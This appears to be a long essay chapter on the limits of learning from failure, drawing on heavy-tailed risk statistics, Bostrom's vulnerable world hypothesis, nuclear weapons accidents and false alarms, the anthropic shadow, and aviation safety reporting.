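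Calculation has not been a reliable substitute for experience here. Nuclear engineers estimate risk by listing ways a plant could fail and assigning each a probability. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares these estimates with actual losses and concludes that the method underestimates the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about a hundred. Specialists in the method reply that many such studies cover only normal operation, or failures that begin inside the plant. That is a fair defence of the method, but a country deciding whether to build reactors needs an estimate that includes external causes, such as the tsunami that started the Fukushima disaster.

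Epidemics are another heavy-tailed harm. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) gathered death toll estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than a thousand people. The median was 76,000 deaths, but the average was 4.9 million. They estimate that among large epidemics, those ten times as deadly are only about four times rarer. They conclude that officials should not compare deaths from a spreading disease with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, as many people did early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

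Taken literally, Cirillo and Taleb's figures imply an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than there are. They therefore capped the toll at the world population of 7.7 billion and transformed the data to fit. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, they estimated a true average of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The historical average is lower because the worst possible epidemics are too rare to have happened yet.

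The exact figure is not very reliable, because only about 25 epidemics were large enough to include and many of the ancient death tolls are guesses. The same heavy tail appeared in each of ten thousand trials that altered every toll at random by up to 20 per cent. But the error in the recorded toll of a plague two thousand years ago may well be larger than that.

Cirillo and Taleb had already applied the method to wars in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They estimated an average up to almost three times the observed one, depending on which wars they counted. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that wars with more than 50,000 deaths seem to occur at random, with no trend over time. If so, several decades without a very large war are weak evidence that the danger has declined.

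Heavy tails affect both thresholds. People who estimate C by averaging past failures will probably underestimate it and wait too long to pay for prevention. Heavy tails also raise q, the share of failures that are ruinous. Suppose only a failure a thousand times as large as the smallest serious one would end the series. One serious failure in a billion would be that large if α were 3, compared with about one in 45 if α were 0.55. With the lower α, the chance of surviving 50 serious failures would be only about a third.

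But no power law can continue forever. A reactor contains a limited amount of fuel, and Cirillo and Taleb needed an upper limit on harm even for disease. Where the limit is below the point of ruin, q is zero, however heavy the tail looks in the data. People therefore need to know what physically limits the harm, which they cannot learn from loss statistics alone.

### Whether power brings the threshold nearer

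Premise 2 is that the worst failure a technology can cause grows with its power, and premise 3 is that for some technologies it becomes too large. Bostrom supports both with a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

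Bostrom's main example is an atomic bomb that is easy to make. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard it would be to build a weapon. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could try to ban nuclear physics or glass, but other scientists would rediscover the secret and plenty of glass would remain. He argues that among millions of people able to destroy a city, hundreds probably would.

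The example shows that failures can be ruinous together even if each one is survivable. It also shows that people may have little control over the threshold for ruin, since the difficulty of making a bomb is a fact of nature.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, as in the present world, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have such different motives that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

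Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Most people would survive a disaster at that level and could learn from it. In that respect, his vulnerable world hypothesis is closer to Häfele's argument than to Bostrom's own earlier one. He chose this threshold because he wants to know when a harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic controls.

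One such control is to make everyone wear a device that records what they do and alerts the police. Bostrom supposes that it might cost $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Devastation would cost more than five years' output, so the scheme would be worth the money if it cut the yearly chance of devastation by more than about 0.2 percentage points. But its other drawbacks are more serious than the expense, and Bostrom acknowledges that building the system would make tyranny more likely even if officials left it switched off.

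He considers such a system in advance because a working surveillance system would take many years to build, while the authorities might have only hours or days to respond if someone published an easy method of mass destruction. International agreements are slow too. He suggests that for some dangers, the measures would have to be in place before everyone could see that they were needed.

We cannot tell from history whether the urn contains a black ball. Suppose people have made 10,000 important inventions, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of being a black ball. They would have had a 37 per cent chance of drawing none so far, so their survival would not be very surprising. But they would also have a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one in the next 10,000. If the urn contained no black balls, they would have been certain to draw none so far.

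Critics object that inventions are not independent draws, because new technologies also protect people from old ones. Vaccines eradicated smallpox, for instance. If every dangerous invention has a remedy, faster progress might shorten the time people are exposed to the danger. Bostrom partly agrees, writing that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable. He wants governments and scientists to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

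But a remedy protects no one until people can use it. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first large vaccination campaigns in Europe and North America began only in December. By official counts, nearly two million people had died by the end of that year. A remedy may also be too weak. Bostrom noted in 2002 that when Australian researchers accidentally made an unusually deadly form of mousepox, it killed half of the vaccinated mice. If an attacker releases a disease even once, defenders may have to protect billions of people.

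Some technologies have nevertheless become safer as they grew more powerful. The deadliest aviation accident is still the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, which killed 583 people, even though manufacturers have since built an airliner certified to carry more than 850 passengers. Airlines now fly several times as many people a year as they did then, usually with far fewer deaths. Aviation is a favourable case, though, because one crash does not spread to other aircraft. Its safety also improved more against accidents than against misuse. In September 2001 hijackers used four airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people, and most of Bostrom's examples likewise involve people who choose to cause harm or have strong reasons to risk it.

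Another criticism concerns the randomness of the draws. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn is too crude a model of how people develop technology, and that luck is hard to prove. Engineers build each technology on others, so he thinks researchers could map the possibilities, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom allows that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour.

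History gives both some support. Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb twelve years before anyone built one. But Admiral William Leahy, an experienced weapons specialist and the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, insisted that it would never go off (Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*). So even correct foresight may fail to persuade the people in charge. A map could also help someone looking for a weapon. Szilard faces a similar dilemma in Bostrom's story of the easy bomb. If he tells other physicists why they should stop publishing, he spreads the dangerous idea, but if he keeps the reason to himself, he will persuade few of them.

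Ćirković also wants to reduce the number of people who would destroy civilisation if they could. He argues that totalitarian rule creates such people, so mass surveillance might increase the danger it is meant to control. His main example is a character in a novel, which is weak evidence. Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of such people would achieve much. Devastation might take anywhere from one of them to a thousand, so halving their number helps only if the full group is large enough to cause it and half the group is not. He guesses that halving it would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

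Nielsen makes the most important correction to the urn metaphor. He now thinks that whether a simple recipe for mass destruction exists depends on more than the laws of physics and the current state of technology, which he once thought settled the question. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic, for example, also depends on how much immunity people already have. When measles reached Fiji in 1875, it killed perhaps a quarter of the population, few of whom had ever been exposed to it. The same virus caused nothing comparable in Europe, where most adults had survived it as children.

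Whether a technology's accidents would be ruinous, or do more harm than their lessons are worth, depends on its safeguards as well as its power, so two reactors of similar power can differ in this respect. At Three Mile Island, about half of the reactor core melted, but a strong containment building kept nearly all the dangerous material inside. The reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable building, and when it exploded in 1986 it spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The accidents also differed in other ways, so the building does not explain the whole difference.

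Premise 2 is therefore sound as a claim about the harm a technology could do without protection. To support Premise 3, people must also show that the safeguards will fail, arrive too late or not exist. Some safeguards come from experience of smaller failures. The multiple barriers in reactors came partly from such experience, and a country that had learned nothing from Windscale might have suffered far more from a meltdown twenty years later.

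## What nuclear weapons show about the limits of trial and error

Nuclear weapons are the main historical example behind premise 3, that some technologies can fail in ways too harmful to accept as a means of learning. Scientists could not cause the weapons' worst effects in order to study them, so they had to calculate them. Two of these calculations are famous, one because it was right and the other because it was wrong.

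### Two predictions

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released might then heat more air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the research, later recalling that he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, soon worked out why it would not happen.

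In 1946, Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument that a nuclear bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire. Such a fire could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed the worst at each step, for instance that every reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce. The United States had already exploded five bombs by then, but the physicists still called for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

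On 1 March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons (the energy of 6 million tons of TNT), but it reached 15. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified records, the authorities had to evacuate 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. Fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen outside the official danger area, one of whom died that September.

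Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the test's unexpectedly large explosion to its fuel, lithium deuteride. Only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, the form the designers were counting on, and the rest added far more energy than they had expected. The National Security Archive notes that the government still keeps its own explanation secret.

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, cites a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave both a best estimate and an upper limit for the yield, and reports that the scientists thought 15 megatons possible. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), written by a historian, however, gives 6 megatons as the highest yield anyone predicted. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had told aircraft to keep far enough away to be safe from a yield even larger than 15 megatons, which may have saved their crews.

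The planners' worst mistake, according to Kunkle and Ristvet, was about fallout. The planners had considered Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 110 miles away, and judged it safe because they expected fallout to take a long time to get there. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that even a bomb of the expected size would have contaminated it, since a 7-megaton test a few weeks later produced a cloud nearly as large. The important winds stayed within about 10 degrees of the forecast, although the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission blamed a change in the wind. Kunkle worked for the laboratory that designed the bomb and Ristvet for the Defense Department, so both had some reason to defend the designers. Yet they concluded that the islanders would have suffered even if the bomb had worked as planned.

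In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord notes that physicists got one of these two predictions right and the other wrong, and he doesn't think humanity should stake its future on a method with that record. But for the atmosphere, the physicists calculated an upper limit by exaggerating every quantity they were unsure of, whereas the 6 megatons predicted for Bravo was a best guess. If Kunkle and Ristvet are right, the upper limit for Bravo held up as well. Foresight can therefore work without experience when people understand a process well enough to calculate an upper limit. The fallout forecast failed because the planners had no such limit and relied on their best guess even though people lived downwind.

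People did learn from the test. The Navy enlarged the danger area tenfold, to 570,000 square miles, and protests around the world helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. In the meantime, the United States and the Soviet Union continued atmospheric testing for years.

### Accidents with bombs

Early American bombs were fairly safe in a crash because crews kept the nuclear material separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s, designers began to seal it inside the bomb so that bombers could attack at short notice. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that only switches and similar devices then prevented a crash from causing a nuclear explosion. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety equipment.

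On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each fell out. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes what happened to them. As the aircraft came apart, cords pulled the safety pins out of the first bomb, as they would have in an attack. Its parachute opened and it went through most of the arming sequence, but a switch set to "safe" kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. The second bomb's parachute failed, which interrupted its arming sequence. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

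The switch on the first bomb worked. But Weaver reports that bombers had flown with the same kind of switch wrongly enabled because of shorted wires or human error. The Air Force had already begun removing the cords, and investigators urged it to move faster. The general problem, that a wrecked aircraft can supply the electricity to arm a bomb, went unaddressed for most of a decade.

In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident would cause a nuclear explosion. Engineers at Sandia then found that they could not tell whether any bomb met it. There had been too few accidents to tell from experience. Air Force aircraft had 25 nuclear weapons accidents between 1950 and January 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. Even if each had carried an 11 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance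 of having none in all 25 would have been about one in twenty (0.89^25 ≈ 0.05). So the record could not rule out a danger a hundred thousand times greater than the limit. The evidence was even weaker than this calculation implies, because many of the early bombs had no nuclear material inside.

The engineers therefore stopped relying on the accident record and started burning and crushing components. They found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and blows forced switches shut. They displayed the ruined parts in a "burned board room" for visiting officials.

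The new bomb design had "strong links", switches that let electricity reach the explosives only after receiving a complicated signal that a fire or short circuit was unlikely to imitate. It also had "weak links", vital parts that would melt and disable the bomb before a fire could destroy the strong links. Engineers can't test a device often enough to prove that it fails only once in a million times. But if two independent devices each fail once in a thousand times, both will fail together once in a million, though it is hard to make sure that one fire can't defeat both.

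The first bomb with the new design entered service in 1977, and Weaver reports that only half the stockpile had it by 1990. Sandia had warned in 1974 that seven kinds of air-delivered weapon needed changes or retirement, but officials mostly delayed, according to the National Security Archive (2022). Some of them took the burned boards as an attack on their management. After a formal review found that nobody could calculate how unsafe the weapons were, senior officials settled for more studies and gradual replacement, since no bomb had gone off by accident. In 1990, after newspaper reports and questions in Congress, the defence secretary stopped the Air Force from loading one suspect missile on bombers standing ready for war.

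The two best-known accidents of the 1960s brought a faster response, though they were not its only cause. In January 1966 a B-52 hit its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. The ordinary explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off when the bombs hit the ground, scattering plutonium. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the Navy took until April to recover it. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Both aircraft were on airborne alert, in which the Air Force kept armed bombers flying around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. The United States ended these flights the day after the Thule crash.

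Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) points out that senior defence officials had already been trying to end the flights for several years. The Department of Defense gives three reasons for ending them: the accidents, the rising cost, and new long-range missiles that made the flights less necessary. The Palomares crash alone was not enough to end them, and it took a second crash even though the cost and the new missiles had already nearly settled the matter.

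### Crises and false warnings

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. When he agreed to withdraw his missiles two days later, he had the message read out on Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between their capitals. The hotline is one of the clearest examples in the history of nuclear weapons of learning from a mistake, because both sides had experienced the danger of slow communication and the remedy was cheap.

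American leaders missed other lessons of the Cuban missile crisis because they did not know what had happened. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crewman's account, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Other witnesses have disputed parts of this story, which became widely known only forty years later.

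Some false warnings led to specific fixes. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had let data for a simulated attack into the live system. Fighters took off before officers checked the radars and satellites and found no sign of an attack. The military then built a separate centre for running tests.

In June 1980, screens at several command posts again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. Congress's auditors examined the failures the following year. The headquarters constantly sent test messages to check its communication lines, and these looked like real warnings except that they listed zero missiles. A faulty chip, worth less than a dollar, had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Engineers changed the test messages to no longer resemble warnings and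 added checks for corrupted data.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the system, but he later said he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for the glow of rockets. Soviet engineers worked on the fault, but the rest of the world did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

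### Two ways to read the record

On a hopeful reading, people kept learning throughout the nuclear age because no failure was severe enough to stop them. No accident caused a nuclear explosion, and no false alarm caused a war. After weapons with sealed-in nuclear material had worrying accidents in the 1960s, engineers redesigned them. Weaver dates the most recent American nuclear weapon accident to 1980, and most specialists at a 2012 workshop were not greatly concerned about the safety of American warheads.

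The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a darker conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which used American military records to compare two theories. High-reliability theorists such as La Porte hold that well-run organisations can operate hazardous technology with almost no serious failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow holds that some systems are so complicated, and their parts so tightly connected, that serious accidents are bound to happen. Sagan thought the record on nuclear weapons would support the first theory, since hardly any organisation has a stronger reason to be careful than those that handle them. He found far more dangerous incidents than he had expected, and they fitted Perrow's theory better.

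He argues that the military learned poorly for reasons that better engineering would not fix. To protect their careers, officers tended to play down incidents or blame low-ranking personnel. Secrecy kept units from hearing about each other's mistakes. Commanders treated near misses as proof that the safeguards had worked.

The false warning of 1979 supports him because a similar error had happened before. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban crisis, radar operators in New Jersey falsely reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, the headquarters that had received that report mistook simulated data for a real attack.

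Sagan also shows how a safety measure can create a new danger, and Thule is his best example. The bomber that crashed there was secretly watching the base's early-warning radar, as the National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* confirms. If the radar went silent, the bomber's crew could tell headquarters whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or the line had merely broken. But if the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, headquarters would have lost both the radar and the aircraft meant to explain the silence, while other sensors would have reported a nuclear explosion. A 1959 Sandia study, published by the National Security Archive, had already warned that somebody might mistake an accident "for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war".

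It is unclear how much luck, rather than safeguards, prevented a nuclear disaster. A defender of the system can say of Goldsboro that designers fit four safety devices because three may fail. Sagan's side can reply that the fourth had failed elsewhere. Settling the argument would require knowing how often that switch failed, and there were too few accidents to show it. Petrov's case is harder to credit to the safeguards, because the warning system had reported an attack and one man decided not to believe it.

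The evidence supports Sagan's view that the organisations learned slowly. Engineers needed only a few years to find the electrical faults and design a remedy once they began their experiments, but the government took more than twenty years to fit it to half the stockpile. The evidence also supports the optimists about the general direction, since warheads and warning systems became safer, although some of the fall in accidents came from flying fewer armed bombers. All this learning concerned accidents and alarms, and nobody has learned by experience how to keep a small nuclear war from becoming a large one.

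### What 81 quiet years can prove

People often cite the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as evidence that nuclear deterrence works. If the risk of nuclear war had been the same every year, it could have been as high as about 3.6 per cent and still left a 5 per cent chance of 81 years without one, since (1 − 0.036)^81 ≈ 0.05.

| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of no war in 81 years | Chance of at least one in the next 81 |
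|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
| 2% | 19% | 81% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | nearly certain |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 per cent. It is much weaker evidence for distinguishing a risk of one in a thousand, which would make nuclear war unlikely in a lifetime, from one in fifty, which would make it likely. The 3.6 per cent figure is only the highest risk that the record does not rule out at the usual 95 per cent standard, and the true risk could be far lower. Someone who in 1945 considered every value of p equally likely would now put next year's risk at about 1.2 per cent, or one in 83. But hardly anyone had reason to start with that belief, and a different starting belief gives a different answer.

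The risk has also varied over time. Bostrom repeats a report that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in October 1962 between a third and a half. If he was right, that month was more dangerous than many quiet decades combined, and the average risk over 81 years is a poor estimate for almost any single year. Experts have also overestimated the risk. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly called it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

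The calculation has another weakness if von Neumann was even roughly right about the effects of a war, because nobody would survive one to record the failure.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes this problem, mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. The worst disasters would have left no observers, so no one can find such a disaster in their own past. The paper calls this gap the anthropic shadow and argues that it leads people to underestimate the danger.

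A simplified example shows how much survivors could underestimate the risk of nuclear war. Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours, each with a 50 per cent chance (P) of a nuclear war, and suppose that 90 per cent of such wars (Q) kill everyone. On average, 500 worlds have a war and 450 of those are left empty. Of the 550 worlds that still have people, only 50 have had a war. Historians who pooled records from the inhabited worlds would therefore estimate the chance of war at about 9 per cent instead of 50. In general, the share of inhabited worlds that have had a war is P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ), which falls to zero as Q approaches 1, for any P below 1.

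Critics accept the arithmetic but question what it means for someone in a single world. An example that John Leslie made well known illustrates their objection. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, because he was far more likely to survive if they did. Similarly, 81 years without a war had a 92 per cent chance of happening if the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent, but only a 1.6 per cent chance if it was 5 per cent. Someone who thought these two risks equally plausible in 1945 should now be about 98 per cent confident in the lower one, rather than the 50 per cent they would still have if they ignored survival as evidence.

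Philosophers have long disputed whether to count one's own existence as evidence, and the critics' side seems stronger for nuclear war than for asteroids. Before the first humans evolved, nobody was there to wonder whether an asteroid would stop them from evolving. But many people alive in 1945 wondered whether they would survive the new weapons, and the ones still alive are in much the same position as the prisoner.

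The shadow also applies only to events that leave no observers. An accidental explosion at Goldsboro would have killed a great many people but left millions of survivors, so the fact that it didn't happen is ordinary evidence about the risk. The same is true of a war between two smaller nuclear powers. And if only 1 per cent of large nuclear wars would kill everyone, then in the example above nearly half the inhabited worlds would have such a war in their history, and the shadow would almost disappear. The shadow's importance therefore depends on how many people would survive.

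Even with no anthropic shadow, the 81-year record is too short to rule out a yearly risk as high as 3.6 per cent.

### Ruin, or only an unbearable cost

A full nuclear war would certainly pass the cost threshold, since no lesson could be worth hundreds of millions of deaths. It would also pass the ruin threshold if it left nobody able to use the lesson. That depends mostly on how much soot burning cities would send into the atmosphere and how badly the resulting nuclear winter would damage harvests.

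In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled how nuclear war would affect food supplies. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from hunger, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and adapt only in limited ways. Even under the highest estimate, more than a billion people would still be alive.

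Researchers disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from an India–Pakistan war and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the world much. Researchers who expect a nuclear winter replied that the simulated district had too little to burn. In 2025, a committee of the US National Academies found serious uncertainty at every stage, from the fires to the effects on harvests.

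Few specialists now expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. Ord, who takes the danger seriously, puts the chance of it causing an existential disaster over the next century at about one in a thousand, partly because people in places such as New Zealand could probably keep growing food. Bostrom was more worried in 2002. He argued that survivors might lose civilisation and that nobody knows how well people living in stone-age conditions would resist extinction. He also pointed out that future arms races might produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did.

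The present evidence on nuclear weapons supports premise 3 in the form Häfele would have given it, that the harm is too great to be an acceptable way to learn. There is much less evidence for Bostrom's stronger form, that nobody is left to learn. The difference matters less to a government than to a philosopher, because either form is reason enough to prevent a nuclear war.

The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from some 70,000 in the mid-1980s, so the worst possible nuclear war would probably be less destructive now. Much of that reduction came through treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. The last of them, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

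## Learning from near misses, small accidents and tests

Aviation is the best evidence against premise 4, that near misses, small accidents and tests will not teach people enough before a disaster. Airliners now crash so rarely that airlines learn much of what they know from flights that landed safely, and flying has kept getting safer.

### How airlines learn from flights that landed

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. When a controller cleared it for the approach, the crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet, and the aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at TWA.

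The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a confidential reporting system that opened in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot, controller or mechanic who has made a mistake or noticed a danger sends NASA a report. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it, sometimes phone the sender for details, and then remove anything that could identify the people involved. If the danger is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it, such as an airport with a confusing sign or the maker of a faulty part. In return, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

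Neither NASA nor the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and serious incidents, can order anyone to make changes. Congress made the board fully independent of the transport department in the mid-1970s, partly because investigators often have to criticize the department's agencies. The board recommends changes, and the FAA has to reply. If the FAA agrees, it rewrites the procedure or orders a repair, and airlines retrain their crews. Later reports show whether the problem has gone away. After the TWA crash, the FAA told controllers to give pilots on such approaches a safe altitude to hold, and it required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are about to hit the ground.

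A crash led the FAA to set up a system for learning about dangers before they cause crashes. This supports the case for trial and error, but the system has since let airlines learn some lessons without a crash.

MIT News' *Study* reports figures compiled by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) for the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight, whether from an accident or a deliberate attack.

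| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell to about a thirty-ninth of its earlier level, roughly halving every decade. American airlines did even better for a time. In the late 1990s the FAA set a goal of cutting the airlines' fatality rate by 80 per cent by 2007. According to slides by Barnett, published by NEXTOR (2019), a group of universities that studies aviation, the risk per boarding in 2007–15 was 98 per cent below its 1994–96 level.

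It is hard to say how much of this came from studying near misses, because Barnett and Reig Torra measured results rather than causes. Barnett credits better equipment, thorough training, and the work of regulators and investigators. But publishing a lesson is not enough. In the countries with the worst records, passengers died 36.5 times as often per boarding in 2018–2022 as in the countries with the best, though airlines in both groups could read the same accident reports.

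The latest figures also depend on very few crashes. In the two safer groups of countries, 153 passengers died in those five years, 123 of them in one Chinese crash. Then, between December 2024 and June 2025, three crashes in countries from these groups killed about 460 passengers in South Korea, Washington and the Indian city of Ahmedabad. These crashes do not undo fifty years of progress, but they show that a few good years are weak evidence about the risk of a rare event.

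### What the Berkeley researchers saw

In the mid-1980s, La Porte and several colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to explain how some organisations do dangerous work with hardly any serious failures. One of them recalls the project in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* (Roberts). They studied air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and a nuclear power plant in California, beginning with a one-day workshop on the carrier *Carl Vinson*. They relied on close observation because they knew too little at first to write a useful questionnaire.

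Such organisations fear that "the first error will be the last trial", according to one definition from the project. La Porte and Consolini found that they cope partly by changing who is in charge. When work is quiet, people follow the normal chain of command. When it gets busy, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, even if that person is junior. In an emergency, everyone takes a role they have rehearsed.

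The researchers also credited constant training and double-checking. On the carriers, one crew member watched while another did a job, and the crew had twenty kinds of communication device in case one failed. Senior people monitored decisions and stepped in only when they saw something about to go wrong. Crews also had good reason to admit mistakes. In a well-known story from the *Carl Vinson*, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft ashore until someone found the tool, and the next day they publicly commended the seaman.

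These findings suggest that people can run a hazardous technology well without repeated disasters, though they do not show that people can do so from the start. Roberts says that all three organisations took many years to become so reliable. In the 1930s, air traffic controllers followed flights by pushing boat-shaped weights across a map and had no direct radio link with pilots.

The researchers also knew little about how the practices had developed, so they could not always tell which ones helped. Roberts repeats a story, probably invented, about an artillery crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist clenched while the gun fired. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man was holding the horses, which the crew no longer used.

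A more serious weakness is the choice of cases. Roberts acknowledges that most studies of this kind start with organisations that the researchers already believe to be reliable. Studying reliable organisations alone does not show whether unreliable ones train and double-check just as often. If they do, those practices cannot explain the difference in reliability.

### Perrow's objection

Perrow's theory, which Scott Sagan tested on nuclear weapons, comes from *Normal Accidents* (1984) and applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to stop and think. A nuclear reactor is both, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetable mix-up can usually wait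 a few days.

Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island. In March 1979 the pumps that normally supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves shut after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, then stuck open. A control room light suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed that the reactor had too much water when it had too little, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

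He thought that adding safety devices could make matters worse, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He also thought that people in a complex system need freedom to improvise, but that a tightly coupled system needs strict central control because there is no time for discussion. He doubted that one organisation could provide both. The Berkeley researchers answer that carriers and control centres do, by moving authority up and down the hierarchy as the work changes.

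Three Mile Island supports Perrow's argument less than it first appears to. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that later stuck open there had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident eighteen months later. At least one person had therefore learned what he needed to know from the near miss. Perrow could reply that companies receive many such warnings, and that the important one is obvious only afterwards.

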